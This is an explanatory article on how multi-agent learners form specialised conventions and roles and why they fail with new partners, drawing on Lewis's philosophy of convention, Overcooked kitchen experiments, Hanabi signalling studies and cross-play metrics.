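# Specialised Conventions and Robustness to New Partners in Multi-Agent Groups

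## What are conventions, roles and new partners?

Agents (people, robots or computer programs) that learn a shared task together usually come to divide the work and rely on each other's habits. These arrangements help as long as the group stays the same. For example, in a small kitchen with two stations, Ana has learned to fill the pots at the left-hand station, and Ben has learned to serve the soup at the right-hand one. They never discussed this arrangement; it developed over a few weeks of cooking together. Then Ana leaves and Cleo takes her place. In Cleo's old kitchen, the left-hand cook served, so she and Ben both pick up plates and nobody fills the pots, although both know how.

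Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from a reward. The central idea in this research, convention, comes from philosophy.

### Conventions

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), started from coordination problems, in which the agents want much the same outcome, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work. The standard example is choosing whether to drive on the left or the right. In two of his other examples, the agents need to act differently from each other. Campers looking for firewood want to walk in different directions, because whoever reaches a patch second finds no wood. Two people whose phone call breaks off want exactly one of them to call back. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, conclude that agents in such cases must do their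 part, and that acting alike may not be enough.

Lewis thought the contrast between acting alike and acting differently was not a real one. The two callers do different things if the options are "call back" and "wait", but they follow the same rule if the options are "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you did not". Likewise, Ana and Ben both follow the rule "fill on the left, serve on the right". So a way of splitting up work can be a convention, just as driving on one side of the road can.

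His full definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and wants everyone to conform provided that all but one do. There is also an incompatible alternative regularity that everyone would have felt the same way about if the others had followed it. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

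*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, though critics have disputed nearly every clause. The most useful criticism for learning programs is Tyler Burge's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned a different one that did the same job. Similarly, a trained program doesn't need beliefs about alternatives for its habit to be conventional, because another training run could have produced a different habit that worked.

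In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) use a simplified version of Lewis's definition, in which a convention is one of many possible solutions that a group of partners happens to converge on. More precisely, a *convention* is a regularity in joint behaviour that solves a coordination problem which had other workable solutions.

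Some workable conventions are better than others. In one of Lewis's payoff tables, two people can meet at any of three places, worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to each of them. Meeting at any of the three is an equilibrium, so once both people are in the habit of going to the worst place, neither gains by going elsewhere alone. A group can therefore be stuck with a poor convention for a long time.

### Roles, specialists and skills

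A *division of labour* is an arrangement in which group members do different parts of a task, and a *role* is the part that one member does. A *specialist*, such as Ana, is an agent that does only some of the subtasks, whether or not it could do the others. A *generalist* does all of them. Ben could have filled the pots on the day Cleo arrived, so the kitchen had *redundancy* (more than one member able to fill a role), but it still produced no soup.

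A skill, unlike a convention, is something the task requires under any workable arrangement. For example, somebody has to be able to fill a pot. Shih and colleagues illustrate the difference with basketball. Dribbling carries over to any teammates, while pointing at the floor to ask for a bounce pass works only with someone who knows the signal.

They also give a smaller example. Two players each pull one of four levers, and they score a point if both pull the same good lever. In context A only one lever is good, so every competent pair pulls it. In context B two levers are good, so each pair settles on one of them, and a player from another pair may have settled on the other. This suggests a practical test, which is to watch many different partners in the same situation. If they all act alike, the task probably forces the action, and if they split among several good actions, the choice is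 a matter of convention. The partners need to come from separate histories, because partners with a shared history might all follow the same convention, as British drivers do when they drive on the left.

A division of labour can rest on convention or on skill. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), a paper on training one agent with many different partners (*population play*), describes a professional kitchen where most chefs can both chop and sauté but only some can handle a specialised tool. Convention can settle who chops, but handling the tool takes skill, so if the chef who does it leaves, the others cannot fix the problem by agreeing on new roles. A split that began as a convention can also become a difference in ability over time, as might have happened if Ana had spent ten years filling pots and never served a bowl.

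### Self-play and cross-play

To compare groups one needs a score. An agent's *policy* is the rule that takes it from what it has observed so far to its next action. For two policies a and b that share one reward, the joint return is

J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Some papers leave the discount out and add up the rewards of one episode.

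Such agents usually train by self-play, in which one learning program controls every player and improves them together. The *self-play score* is the return agents earn with their training partners, which is J(a, a) when all of them follow the same policy. The *cross-play score*, J(a, b), is the return they earn with partners from a separate training run or a different method.

Suppose two crews train in identical kitchens. In the Red crew, the left-hand cook fills the bowls and the right-hand cook serves them. In the Blue crew, these roles are swapped. The numbers below are invented and show bowls of soup served per hour.

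| | Red cook on the right | Blue cook on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cook on the left** | 20 | 4 |
| **Blue cook on the left** | 2 | 20 |

Each crew serves 20 bowls with its own members, so the two crews look equally good when observed separately. When a Red cook works on the left and a Blue cook on the right, both fill pots. If they swap sides, both serve, which is what happened to Cleo and Ben. The average score is 20 in self-play and 3 in cross-play, and the difference of 17 is the *self-play to cross-play gap*.

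In this table, the clash of conventions causes the whole gap, but only because the example stipulates that all four cooks are equally able. Real agents may not be, so some or all of a measured gap may have other causes. The *robustness cost* is only the return that a group loses with new partners because it relies on a specialised convention.

### A formal definition

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Sriraman and colleagues turned this picture into a definition. A system of conventions is a collection of sets of policies. Any two policies a and b from the same set must satisfy

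J(a, b) ≥ min(J(a, a), J(b, b)) − ε

and any two policies from different sets must satisfy

J(a, b) ≤ min(J(a, a), J(b, b)) − δ

where ε is small, possibly zero, and δ is larger than ε. In words: take the lower of the two self-play scores as the benchmark. Partners who share a convention fall short of it by ε at most, and partners with different conventions fall short by δ at least.

In the invented kitchens, a Red cook and a Blue cook together serve 3 bowls, averaged over who stands where. That is 17 below the benchmark of 20, so they count as having different conventions for any δ up to 17. A new crew, Crimson, trained on its own but fills on the left, like Red. It is slightly slower, serving 18 bowls by itself and 17 alongside a Red cook. That is 1 below the benchmark of 18, so with ε = 1 Red and Crimson share a convention although they never trained together.

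Using the lower of the two scores as the benchmark is sensible because it helps avoid mistaking a weak partner for an incompatible one. If the Crimson crew had made only 8 bowls by itself and 9 with a Red cook, comparing that 9 with Red's 20 would have led to this mistake. But a cook who does well with her usual partner but gets lost when someone leaves the ladle in an odd place can also fall δ short with a stranger. The definition uses only returns, so it cannot identify why a pair did badly.

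The definition also handles adaptable agents poorly. A cook who could work either the Red way or the Blue way cannot belong to both conventions, because her score with a copy of herself would have to be at least δ lower than itself. In the October 2026 version, Sriraman and colleagues dropped both thresholds and allowed conventions to overlap. They find the conventions in a given population by grouping policies by their patterns of cross-play returns.

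The April formula can also count two policies as compatible when they fail because both players take the same role. Suppose the kitchen has no left or right, and a policy is "always serve". Two cooks who follow it serve nothing together, so the self-play score and the benchmark are both zero, and the formula counts them as perfectly compatible. The Red and Blue example avoids this only because every cook can see which station she has. For tasks with built-in positions, Sriraman and colleagues suggest assigning the positions at random and letting each policy depend on the position it gets. They also acknowledge that one of their two grouping methods assumes any two followers of a convention are compatible, which can be false when players must take distinct roles and nothing in the environment determines who takes which role.

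Trained populations may not divide neatly into compatible groups. According to the April version, compatibility can be non-transitive, so a may work with b, and b with c, while a and c fail together. The formula is best treated as an idealisation and checked against a cross-play table each time.

### Two problems about strangers

A *new partner*, or stranger, is a co-player that an agent has not trained with or agreed on a plan with. Researchers have posed the problem of working with strangers in two ways, which differ in how many of the agents one designs and in what the designers may agree on beforehand.

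In *ad hoc teamwork*, a designer builds one agent that must work with whatever teammates it is given. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) proposed this as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, together with a test. The tester draws a competent team from a pool of agents, replaces a random member with the candidate and records the score. After many repetitions with two candidates, the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. In their example, a robot footballer that joins a team without a goalkeeper should notice this and go in goal. In the kitchen, Cleo is the agent being designed and Ben is fixed. Her *best response*, the policy that earns the highest return with a given partner, is to put down the plate and fill the pots, but she has to discover this quickly.

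*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem. First, the teammates have not coordinated beforehand, which rules out preset roles and joint training. Second, the agent cannot change how its teammates work. Third, everyone shares a goal, although a teammate may also have side interests, such as a striker's bonus for scoring.

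*Zero-shot coordination* is instead the problem of finding a training method that lets separately trained agents coordinate when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several companies whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic situations that nobody foresaw. The companies may agree in advance on how to train their cars, but not on what the cars will do. Each company then trains its cars alone, and the cars must coordinate with no time to learn about one another. Two cookery schools in this position could agree on a teaching method, but not on a rule that the left-hand cook fills.

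So a zero-shot agent can assume that its partners were also designed to work with strangers, but Cleo cannot. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, regard this as an advantage of the zero-shot problem. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, teams that score well in self-play often rely on arbitrary private signals, and an outsider may have no sensible way to play well with them. However, *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) argues that the zero-shot problem may be unrealistic because it assumes that the exact problem is common knowledge among all the agents, which is Lewis's demanding condition applied to the task.

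Researchers use the terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards, while *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats the two terms as mostly synonymous. The distinction is worth keeping because success at one problem does not guarantee success at the other. Agents trained separately for zero-shot coordination might work well with each other but fail with a partner that was not trained that way.

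Hu and colleagues criticise self-play because it can produce "highly specialized conventions that do not carry over to novel partners". Do groups in general gain output by settling on a specialised convention, then lose that gain when a member is replaced by someone who does not share it? Either half of this claim could be false. A fixed split of the work might produce no more than two generalists would. A newcomer might fail because they lack skill, or might learn the convention within minutes, so that the group loses almost no output.

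## When does a fixed division of labour pay?

A fixed split raises output only if the same agents would produce less as generalists. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of restaurant. In a fine-dining kitchen, one chef makes the sauces and another does the roasting, while fry cooks work side by side, each grilling and assembling whole orders. Fine dining produces complex meals, but the chefs need long training and the kitchen struggles if one of them is away. Fry cooks can cover for each other and produce a lot of food.

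### Where the gain comes from

The most obvious benefit of a fixed split is less interference. In a kitchen with one pot at the end of a narrow aisle, two cooks who each make whole soups will queue for the pot and block the aisle. If one cook only fills the pot and the other only serves the soup, they are less likely to need the same spot at the same time.

Specialists also spend less time switching between jobs, for example walking back across the kitchen to swap an onion for a bowl, but they may wait more. If Ana's part of each soup takes three minutes and Ben's takes one, Ben waits for two minutes out of every three.

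A known split also reduces doubt about what the partner will do. Without one, Ben has to guess whether Ana is about to fetch a bowl before deciding whether to fetch one himself. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that roles reduce this doubt, leave each member fewer actions to choose from and lighten the mental load. They caution that the limits that make specialising worthwhile for people may not apply to artificial agents.

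### How much would a second generalist add?

Mieczkowski and colleagues' model deals only with interference. It adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If a fraction f of the job can go s times as fast and the rest must run serially, the speed-up for the whole job is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For example, if half the job can be done twice as fast, the overall speedup S is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. Even with unlimited processors, S could not exceed 2, because the serial half would take as long as before.

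In the adapted version, a task consists of several subtasks. Let f be the fraction of the total time that one subtask takes, N the number of agents, and B the number of agents who can do that subtask at once. Adding the Nth agent speeds up the subtask by

s = min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B)

and speeds up the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ(f/s)

where the sum runs over all the subtasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues call S the *parallelizability* of the task.

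One-onion soup, for example, has four subtasks: carrying the onion to the pot, cooking, bringing a bowl to the pot, and serving. Suppose each takes a quarter of the time and there are two cooks. If both cooks can work on any subtask at the same time, s is 2/1 = 2 for every subtask, the sum is 4 × (0.25/2) = 0.5, and S is 2. If only one cook at a time can do two of the subtasks, s is 1/1 = 1 for those two, the sum is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75, and S falls to 1.33. If all four subtasks have this limit, S is 1, and a second generalist does not speed up the work.

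To apply this to a kitchen, Mieczkowski and colleagues estimate f from walking distances, with a fixed allowance for cooking. B depends on the number of workstations, such as pots, and on how congested the route is. They measure congestion by how many of the shortest paths between places in the kitchen run through each stretch of floor. As printed, B is the smaller of the workstation and congestion scores. But the congestion score rises as a route gets busier, so the formula makes sense only if one first converts high congestion into low capacity.

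The formula compares two generalists with one, so the argument for specialists is indirect. If a second generalist would mostly queue, that agent's time is better spent on a different part of the job. Suppose each of the four subtasks takes a minute, so a lone cook finishes a soup every four minutes. With S at 1.33, two generalists finish one every three minutes. If Ana instead does the first two subtasks and Ben the last two, they never need the same station, and once they get going they finish a soup every two minutes. But if Ana does three subtasks and Ben does one, they take three minutes per soup, the same as the generalists. A low S therefore leaves specialists room to do better, provided the work divides fairly evenly. When S is already 2, two equally able specialists cannot beat the generalists unless the split also saves something else, such as switching time.

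The model can also underestimate generalists. In the example with S at 1.33, two generalists who started two minutes apart would never reach the same subtask at the same time, so they too could finish a soup every two minutes. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that Amdahl's law assumes subtasks do not overlap, so their model leaves out generalists who switch roles and cases where both kinds of team do equally well. They also assume that switching carries no penalty and that all agents are equally able. S is therefore better for ranking kitchens than for predicting how much soup they will make.

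### When the reward favours specialists

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) examines the reward instead of the layout. Each agent divides its effort among several tasks. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer rule turns the task scores into a team reward. Agents that behave differently do strictly better than identical ones if the inner rule gives higher scores for uneven effort (Schur-convex) and the outer rule gives higher rewards for even scores (Schur-concave). Reversing both removes the benefit.

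For example, suppose Ana and Ben each have an hour to divide between filling pots and serving. The score for each task is the longer of the two cooks' times on it, because two half-hours by different people don't add up to an hour's work. The team's reward is the lower of the two scores, because filled pots are worthless if nobody serves. If each cook specialises in a different task, both scores are 1 and so is the reward. If each cook splits the hour evenly, the reward is ½, and if both only fill, it is zero. But if every task needs two people, so that its score is the shorter of the two times, specialists earn nothing, while cooks who split their time evenly still earn ½.

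This kind of reward can represent the benefit of sticking to one job, which Mieczkowski and colleagues' model leaves out, but the theory doesn't include movement or the passing of time. How the shape of the reward interacts with a changing environment remains an open question.

### Measuring specialisation

To test their model, Mieczkowski and colleagues needed a number for how specialised a pair of agents was. They counted how often each agent did each of seven things, such as picking up an onion, putting it in the pot or serving soup, and converted the counts into proportions, P₁ for one agent and P₂ for the other. If M is the average of P₁ and P₂, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between them is

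JSD = ½ D(P₁‖M) + ½ D(P₂‖M)

Here D(P‖M) is the sum of P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) over all actions a. It is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if both agents take each action in the same proportion and 1 if they have no actions in common.

Intermediate values are less intuitive. If filling and serving are the only two actions, and Ana spends three-quarters of her time filling while Ben spends three-quarters of his serving, their divergence is only 0.19. To reach 0.5, the level at which Mieczkowski and colleagues call a pair specialised, each would have to spend about 89% of the time on their main job.

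The measure depends only on how often each agent does each task. Two cooks who swapped jobs every hour would score zero over a day, although they divided the labour at every moment. A high score also does not show whether either cook could do the other's job.

### Three experiments in simulated kitchens

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran their experiments in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents earn a shared reward for delivering soup. For the first experiment, they built 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, varying the workstations and using five recipes with one to three ingredients. They trained five pairs of agents in each kitchen, each with a different random seed (a number that determines the chance events in training), and kept the highest-scoring pair.

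Most pairs ended up near one extreme or the other. About 75% had a divergence of at least 0.5, and 49% were above 0.9, while 22% were below 0.1. Pairs specialised more in kitchens with one pot than with two (a mean of 0.77 against 0.57), and more with the most congested routes than with the least congested (0.86 against 0.61). Extra bowls and serving stations made no significant difference. Pairs specialised least on recipes with one ingredient, and slightly more on those with two ingredients than on those with three.

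These results fit the model loosely. The correlation between S and the divergence was −0.49, so pairs tended to specialise less where S was higher. Mieczkowski and colleagues also fitted a classifier that used S to predict whether a pair would specialise. It was right 74.2% of the time, which is no better than always guessing "specialists" (about 75%). However, they had weighted the classifier to take more account of the rarer generalists, which can lower its overall accuracy. When it predicted generalists, it was right only 46% of the time.

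Part of the problem was that agents specialised more in larger kitchens, whatever the bottlenecks, so Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed the kitchen at five squares by five in the second experiment. They combined six layouts, one or two pots, four workstation arrangements and three recipes to make 144 cases, and trained ten pairs in each. They excluded four cases. The best pair were specialists in 81 of the remaining cases and generalists in 59. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was right in 90.9% of the cases held back for testing, compared with an expected rate of about 58% for always guessing "specialists".

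The number of pots had a large effect on divergence, which averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The evidence for an effect of floor plan is weaker because it comes mostly from one layout. A long divider across the kitchen produced a mean of 0.75, while the other five layouts all fell between 0.30 and 0.40.

Both experiments recorded which strategy the best-scoring pair had learned, but neither compared a specialist team with a generalist team in the same kitchen. The results are only indirect evidence about which strategy is better, because training can miss the best one.

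The third experiment suggests that agents often specialise even when they would do better as generalists. Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged the kitchen in stages without changing the best strategy, which for three-onion soup was for both agents to be generalists. The larger kitchens had a larger state space, so the agents had more possible situations to learn about. When the agents could walk into the added space, their mean divergence, which measures specialisation, rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while their mean reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. With one-onion soup, divergence also rose, from 0.75 to 1.00, but the reward did not reliably change.

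Mieczkowski and colleagues explain specialisation by arguing that a single role is easier to learn. A specialist has fewer routes and workstations to learn, so training may settle on specialists when exploring is hard, even if two generalists would eventually do better. They claim that larger state spaces led to more specialisation even when the agents could not enter the added space. But the tables in their appendix show no significant link between kitchen size and divergence in that condition, for either recipe. The samples are also small, with ten runs for each combination of size, recipe and condition. In some combinations, only five or six runs produced agents that did any meaningful cooking.

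Still, the result is a good reason not to infer that specialising is beneficial just because a trained team specialises. The team may have found the strategy that was easiest to learn.

### Who gets which role?

Even when a fixed split is worthwhile, the possible assignments may be equally good, as with the Red and Blue crews. Training still settles on one of them because small accidental differences between the agents grow.

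Suppose Ana fills with probability p and otherwise serves, and Ben fills with probability q and otherwise serves. They make 20 bowls an hour if they choose different jobs and none if they choose the same job. Their expected output is

20[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

As p rises, this changes at a rate of 20(1 − 2q). So Ana should fill more if Ben fills less than half the time, and less if he fills more than half the time. The same holds for Ben. When both probabilities are exactly ½, neither cook can gain by changing alone, and they average 10 bowls. But if Ana starts at 0.51, Ben does slightly better by serving more, which makes it better for Ana to fill more, and so on until she always fills and he always serves. If Ben starts at 0.51 instead, they end up in the opposite roles.

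If both cooks had to use the same probability, they could never average more than 10 bowls. They would need something to tell them apart, such as their stations.

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found a similar pattern with small language models, which chose their actions from a menu. Each agent used the same underlying model plus a private adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. In one of the games, Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river, and the apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. The agents are rewarded for the total number of apples eaten, so the group has to both clean the river and eat apples.

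Nobody assigned the agents roles, but three became eaters, who ate about 57 to 60 apples each, and three became cleaners, who ate none. The seventh hardly moved. (The eaters' combined total of more than 170 exceeds the team's average of 93 apples per episode in the main evaluation, presumably because the figures come from different runs or periods.) When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged only 0.1 apples. At times everyone cleaned or everyone ate, leaving the other job undone.

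The shared adapter could probably have represented separate roles but failed to learn them. The prompt that Mao and Perrault show for Cleanup includes the agent's number, so in principle a single set of weights could have learned a rule such as "clean if your number is 0, 4 or 5". Private adapters made it easier for differences to build up, but when the agents had to write out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, they all ate apples and no stable roles appeared. The team averaged about 60 apples, with wide variation between episodes.

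The eaters were agents 1, 3 and 6. There were 140 ways to choose three eaters, three cleaners and one bystander, and if the agents were interchangeable, there was no reason to prefer this one. Mao and Perrault explain that the random seed sets the adapters' starting weights, which determine the role each agent drifts towards. Chance events in early games also matter, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores above average. But they checked the role split in only one training run, so they did not show that the roles would have been assigned differently with other seeds.

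People can use focal points, options that stand out to everyone involved, to settle who does what. In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, most pairs of players finished a game with an efficient division of labour. Based on a computational model fitted to their choices, players seem to have been guided by how closely their own actions resembled one of the task's focal points. Agents that learn from scratch start with no shared sense of what stands out, so separate training runs can easily settle on different assignments.

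### Does the team depend on its split?

We cannot tell from a team's score whether its members need each other. A simple test is to remove each agent's partner and see what the agent can do alone. Mao and Perrault ran this test on pairs of language-model agents in two Overcooked kitchens, both with a barrier between the cooks.

In the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, each side has everything needed to make soup. The trained pair averaged 6.8 deliveries without ever handing anything to each other. One agent did most of the cooking, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. When run alone, one agent made 4 deliveries and the other made 2. Together, these solo scores nearly match the pair's average, so there is little sign that either agent relied on the other.

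In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained pair averaged 7.6 deliveries by passing items across the counter. Neither agent delivered anything when run alone.

Mao and Perrault treat the second result as direct evidence of coordination. The pair did coordinate, but the two zeros add little evidence of it, since the floor plan already shows that nobody can deliver soup alone in that kitchen. The test is more informative where one agent could do the whole job. An agent that then delivers alone must have all the skills the job requires. An agent that fails may lack some of those skills, may have them but be waiting for an absent partner, or may behave oddly because having no partner is so unfamiliar.

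Running agents alone also cannot show whether they depend on a particular convention. An agent in Forced Coordination might need a partner who puts onions on one particular part of the counter, or it might manage with anyone who passes it an onion. It would score zero alone in either case, so distinguishing the two requires testing it with a different partner.

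## What goes wrong when a partner is replaced?

When Cleo takes Ana's place, she and Ben can fail in several ways. They may both do the same job and leave another undone, or one may misread what the other means by an action. Cleo may do something that puts the kitchen in a state Ben has never seen. Ben may also not know how to do a job, because Ana always did it for him. These failures all lead to much the same result, so one has to look at what each cook did to tell them apart.

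### Early tests with human-like partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the simulated Overcooked kitchen to study this problem. Agents trained in self-play had already done well against human experts in Go and other competitive games without training against humans. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this success would not carry over to cooperation. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes, but when players share a reward, a mistake hurts them both. In one of their examples, an agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner responds well, but the partner responds badly and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

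Researchers recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens and trained a program to imitate them. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the imitation program, they struggled to score even as well as a second imitation program did. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the imitation program played worse than the agents. But an agent that had trained with the same imitation program scored much higher with it, so the partner's weakness explains only part of the drop.

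Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and had each play with one type of agent. Agents trained with a human model again did better overall than self-play agents, but by less than in simulation. The researchers guess that people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adapted to it.

### Four partners that each do part of the job

Human-like partners differ from an agent's training partners in many ways at once, which makes failures hard to diagnose. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used simpler partners that each followed a fixed script.

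PopGen is a method for producing varied training partners. A language model writes more descriptions of ways to play than it needs, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and selects the best. It turns each of these into a program that plays the game. Another model checks recordings of the program against the description, and an adviser model suggests corrections. This repeats until the program matches its description often enough or the attempts run out. In Overcooked, the final programs followed their descriptions in about 63% of test episodes.

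Teiletche and colleagues then trained an agent, which they call the cooperator, with four of these programs. In this training, which they call PopPlay, the programs stayed fixed and the cooperator practised more with those it did badly with. For comparison, they trained another cooperator, called the "self-play cooperator" below, with four partners that had each learned by self-play from a different random seed.

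The test used four new partners, none of which could do the whole job. One loads onions into the pot and starts it cooking. Another loads onions but never starts the pot. The other two only serve. One of them fetches a dish and delivers soup, while the other waits at the pot until the soup is ready. The table shows what the cooperator did in an average episode.

| Cooperator | What the partner does | Onions loaded | Pots started | Dishes fetched | Soups served |
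|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | Loads and starts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.96 | 5.55 |
| **Self-play** | Loads only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.47 | 0.00 |
| **Self-play** | Fetches and serves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Self-play** | Waits and serves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **PopPlay** | Loads and starts | 0.23 | 0.22 | 10.62 | 8.14 |
| **PopPlay** | Loads only | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2.34 | 0.72 |
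| **PopPlay** | Fetches and serves | 5.18 | 4.85 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| **PopPlay** | Waits and serves | 5.20 | 4.85 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

### Both agents take the same role

The self-play cooperator works well with a partner that loads and starts the pots. It fetches about eight dishes and serves between five and six soups per episode. But when the partner also serves, the cooperator never loads an onion, so neither has any soup to serve and the team's reward is zero. The cooperator also fetches very few dishes, presumably because nothing is cooking.

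The PopPlay cooperator changes roles depending on its partner. It serves about eight soups when its partner loads the onions and starts the pot. With a partner that serves, it loads about five onions, starts the pot about as often and leaves the serving to its partner.

The counts don't show whether the self-play cooperator could have loaded onions. Missing skill is a less likely explanation for a mismatch in another of Teiletche and colleagues' tasks, where two agents earn 2 points if they meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. Self-play policies each tended to favour one landmark, and in one run all four policies chose the western one. With a partner that always went to the farthest landmark, the self-play cooperator averaged only 0.80 points, compared with 1.60 for PopPlay. But it earned the full 2 points with a partner that went to whichever landmark was closest to its teammate,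 which suggests that a clash of conventions does little harm if either agent adapts.

In Carroll and colleagues' study, people often adapted to the self-play agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, the agents stuck to one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, but people learned to stay clear.

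### An agent misreads a signal

In Hanabi, a player can use a turn to tell a teammate which of the teammate's cards have a certain colour or number. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, describes two agents, trained in separate runs of the same method, that gave colour hints different private meanings. One, the discard agent, used them to mean that the teammate could probably discard their fourth card. The other, the play agent, used the choice of colour to indicate which card the teammate should play.

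Suppose the play agent hints "red" to get the discard agent to play a particular card. The discard agent may instead throw away its fourth card, as it did after 37% to 45% of colour hints (depending on the colour) when it played with a copy of itself. The team may have needed that card, and the intended card stays in the discard agent's hand. If the discard agent gives the hint, the play agent may play a card that doesn't fit, and the team loses one of its three lives.

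*The Hanabi Challenge* paired ten agents from this training method with each other and with one agent from another method. Each agent scored at least 20 out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. The scoring rule made the drop look more severe, because a team that lost all its lives got zero, however many cards it had played correctly.

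Separate training doesn't always produce different signals. Agents trained with the other method, Rainbow, reached nearly the same strategy in every run. They seldom gave colour hints and mostly used number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. *The Hanabi Challenge* suggests that this may be partly because these agents remembered only the last action, which left them fewer strategies to choose from.

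Private meanings are useful as well as risky, and *The Convention Gap* (2026) measures how much Hanabi players use them. It calculates how often a player's chosen cards would be expected to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracts how often they actually failed. The study applied this measure to five levels of trained agents. Agents at the lowest level interpreted past actions only literally, and those at each higher level inferred more from them.

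Judged by the literal content of hints, the lowest-level agents should have failed on 7.8% of the cards they played. They actually failed on about 6.2%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The highest-level agents took much bigger risks, with a literal failure rate of 24.1%, but they failed on only about 2.4%, a gap of 21.7 points. If their partner's hints had carried only their literal content, an agent taking the same risks would have failed about ten times as often. A partner with a conflicting code could be even worse, because its hints would be misleading.

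In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) stopped agents of this type from using conventions in particular situations. Blocking conventions in one important situation reduced performance only slightly, because the agents conveyed the meaning in other situations. Blocking them in several situations at once reduced it by far more than the sum of the separate losses. This suggests that a newcomer who misunderstands one signal may be manageable, while one who misunderstands several could ruin the game, although the experiment blocked signals rather than having a partner misread them.

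### The newcomer creates an unfamiliar situation

Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen with a top pot and a bottom pot, where the self-play agents used only the top pot during training. When an agent was paired with a person who had decided to fill the bottom pot, it kept waiting at the top pot for them to finish the soup there, although there was useful work to do elsewhere.

Using only the top pot could be a convention, but the agent didn't need to share one with the person to serve soup from the bottom pot. It already knew how to serve, and serving the finished soup would have made sense whatever the person's habits were. It failed because training had given it little or no experience of soup in the bottom pot. One could test this explanation by giving the agent its usual partner and starting the game with soup already in that pot. If the agent still ignored the soup, the unfamiliar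 state would be enough to cause the failure, even without a new partner. Carroll and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe their account of the episode as speculation.

An agent can also wait at the wrong pot when its teammates and situation are familiar. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) noticed agents that had trained together crowding around one pot while a finished soup sat in another. Sometimes one agent blocked another's path, and neither moved until a random action broke the deadlock or the episode ended. Tomilin and colleagues saw these problems repeatedly but didn't count them. A replacement test therefore needs a comparison with the original team, or researchers may attribute to the newcomer a weakness the team already had.

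A partner that follows different conventions can put an agent in unfamiliar situations. SmartBot, a Hanabi program with hand-written rules, infers what its cards might be by assuming that its teammates follow the same rules. If they don't, it can conclude that no possible card fits what it has observed. *The Hanabi Challenge* paired SmartBot with the paper's trained agents, which made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible, and SmartBot crashed in every game. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams still scored zero.

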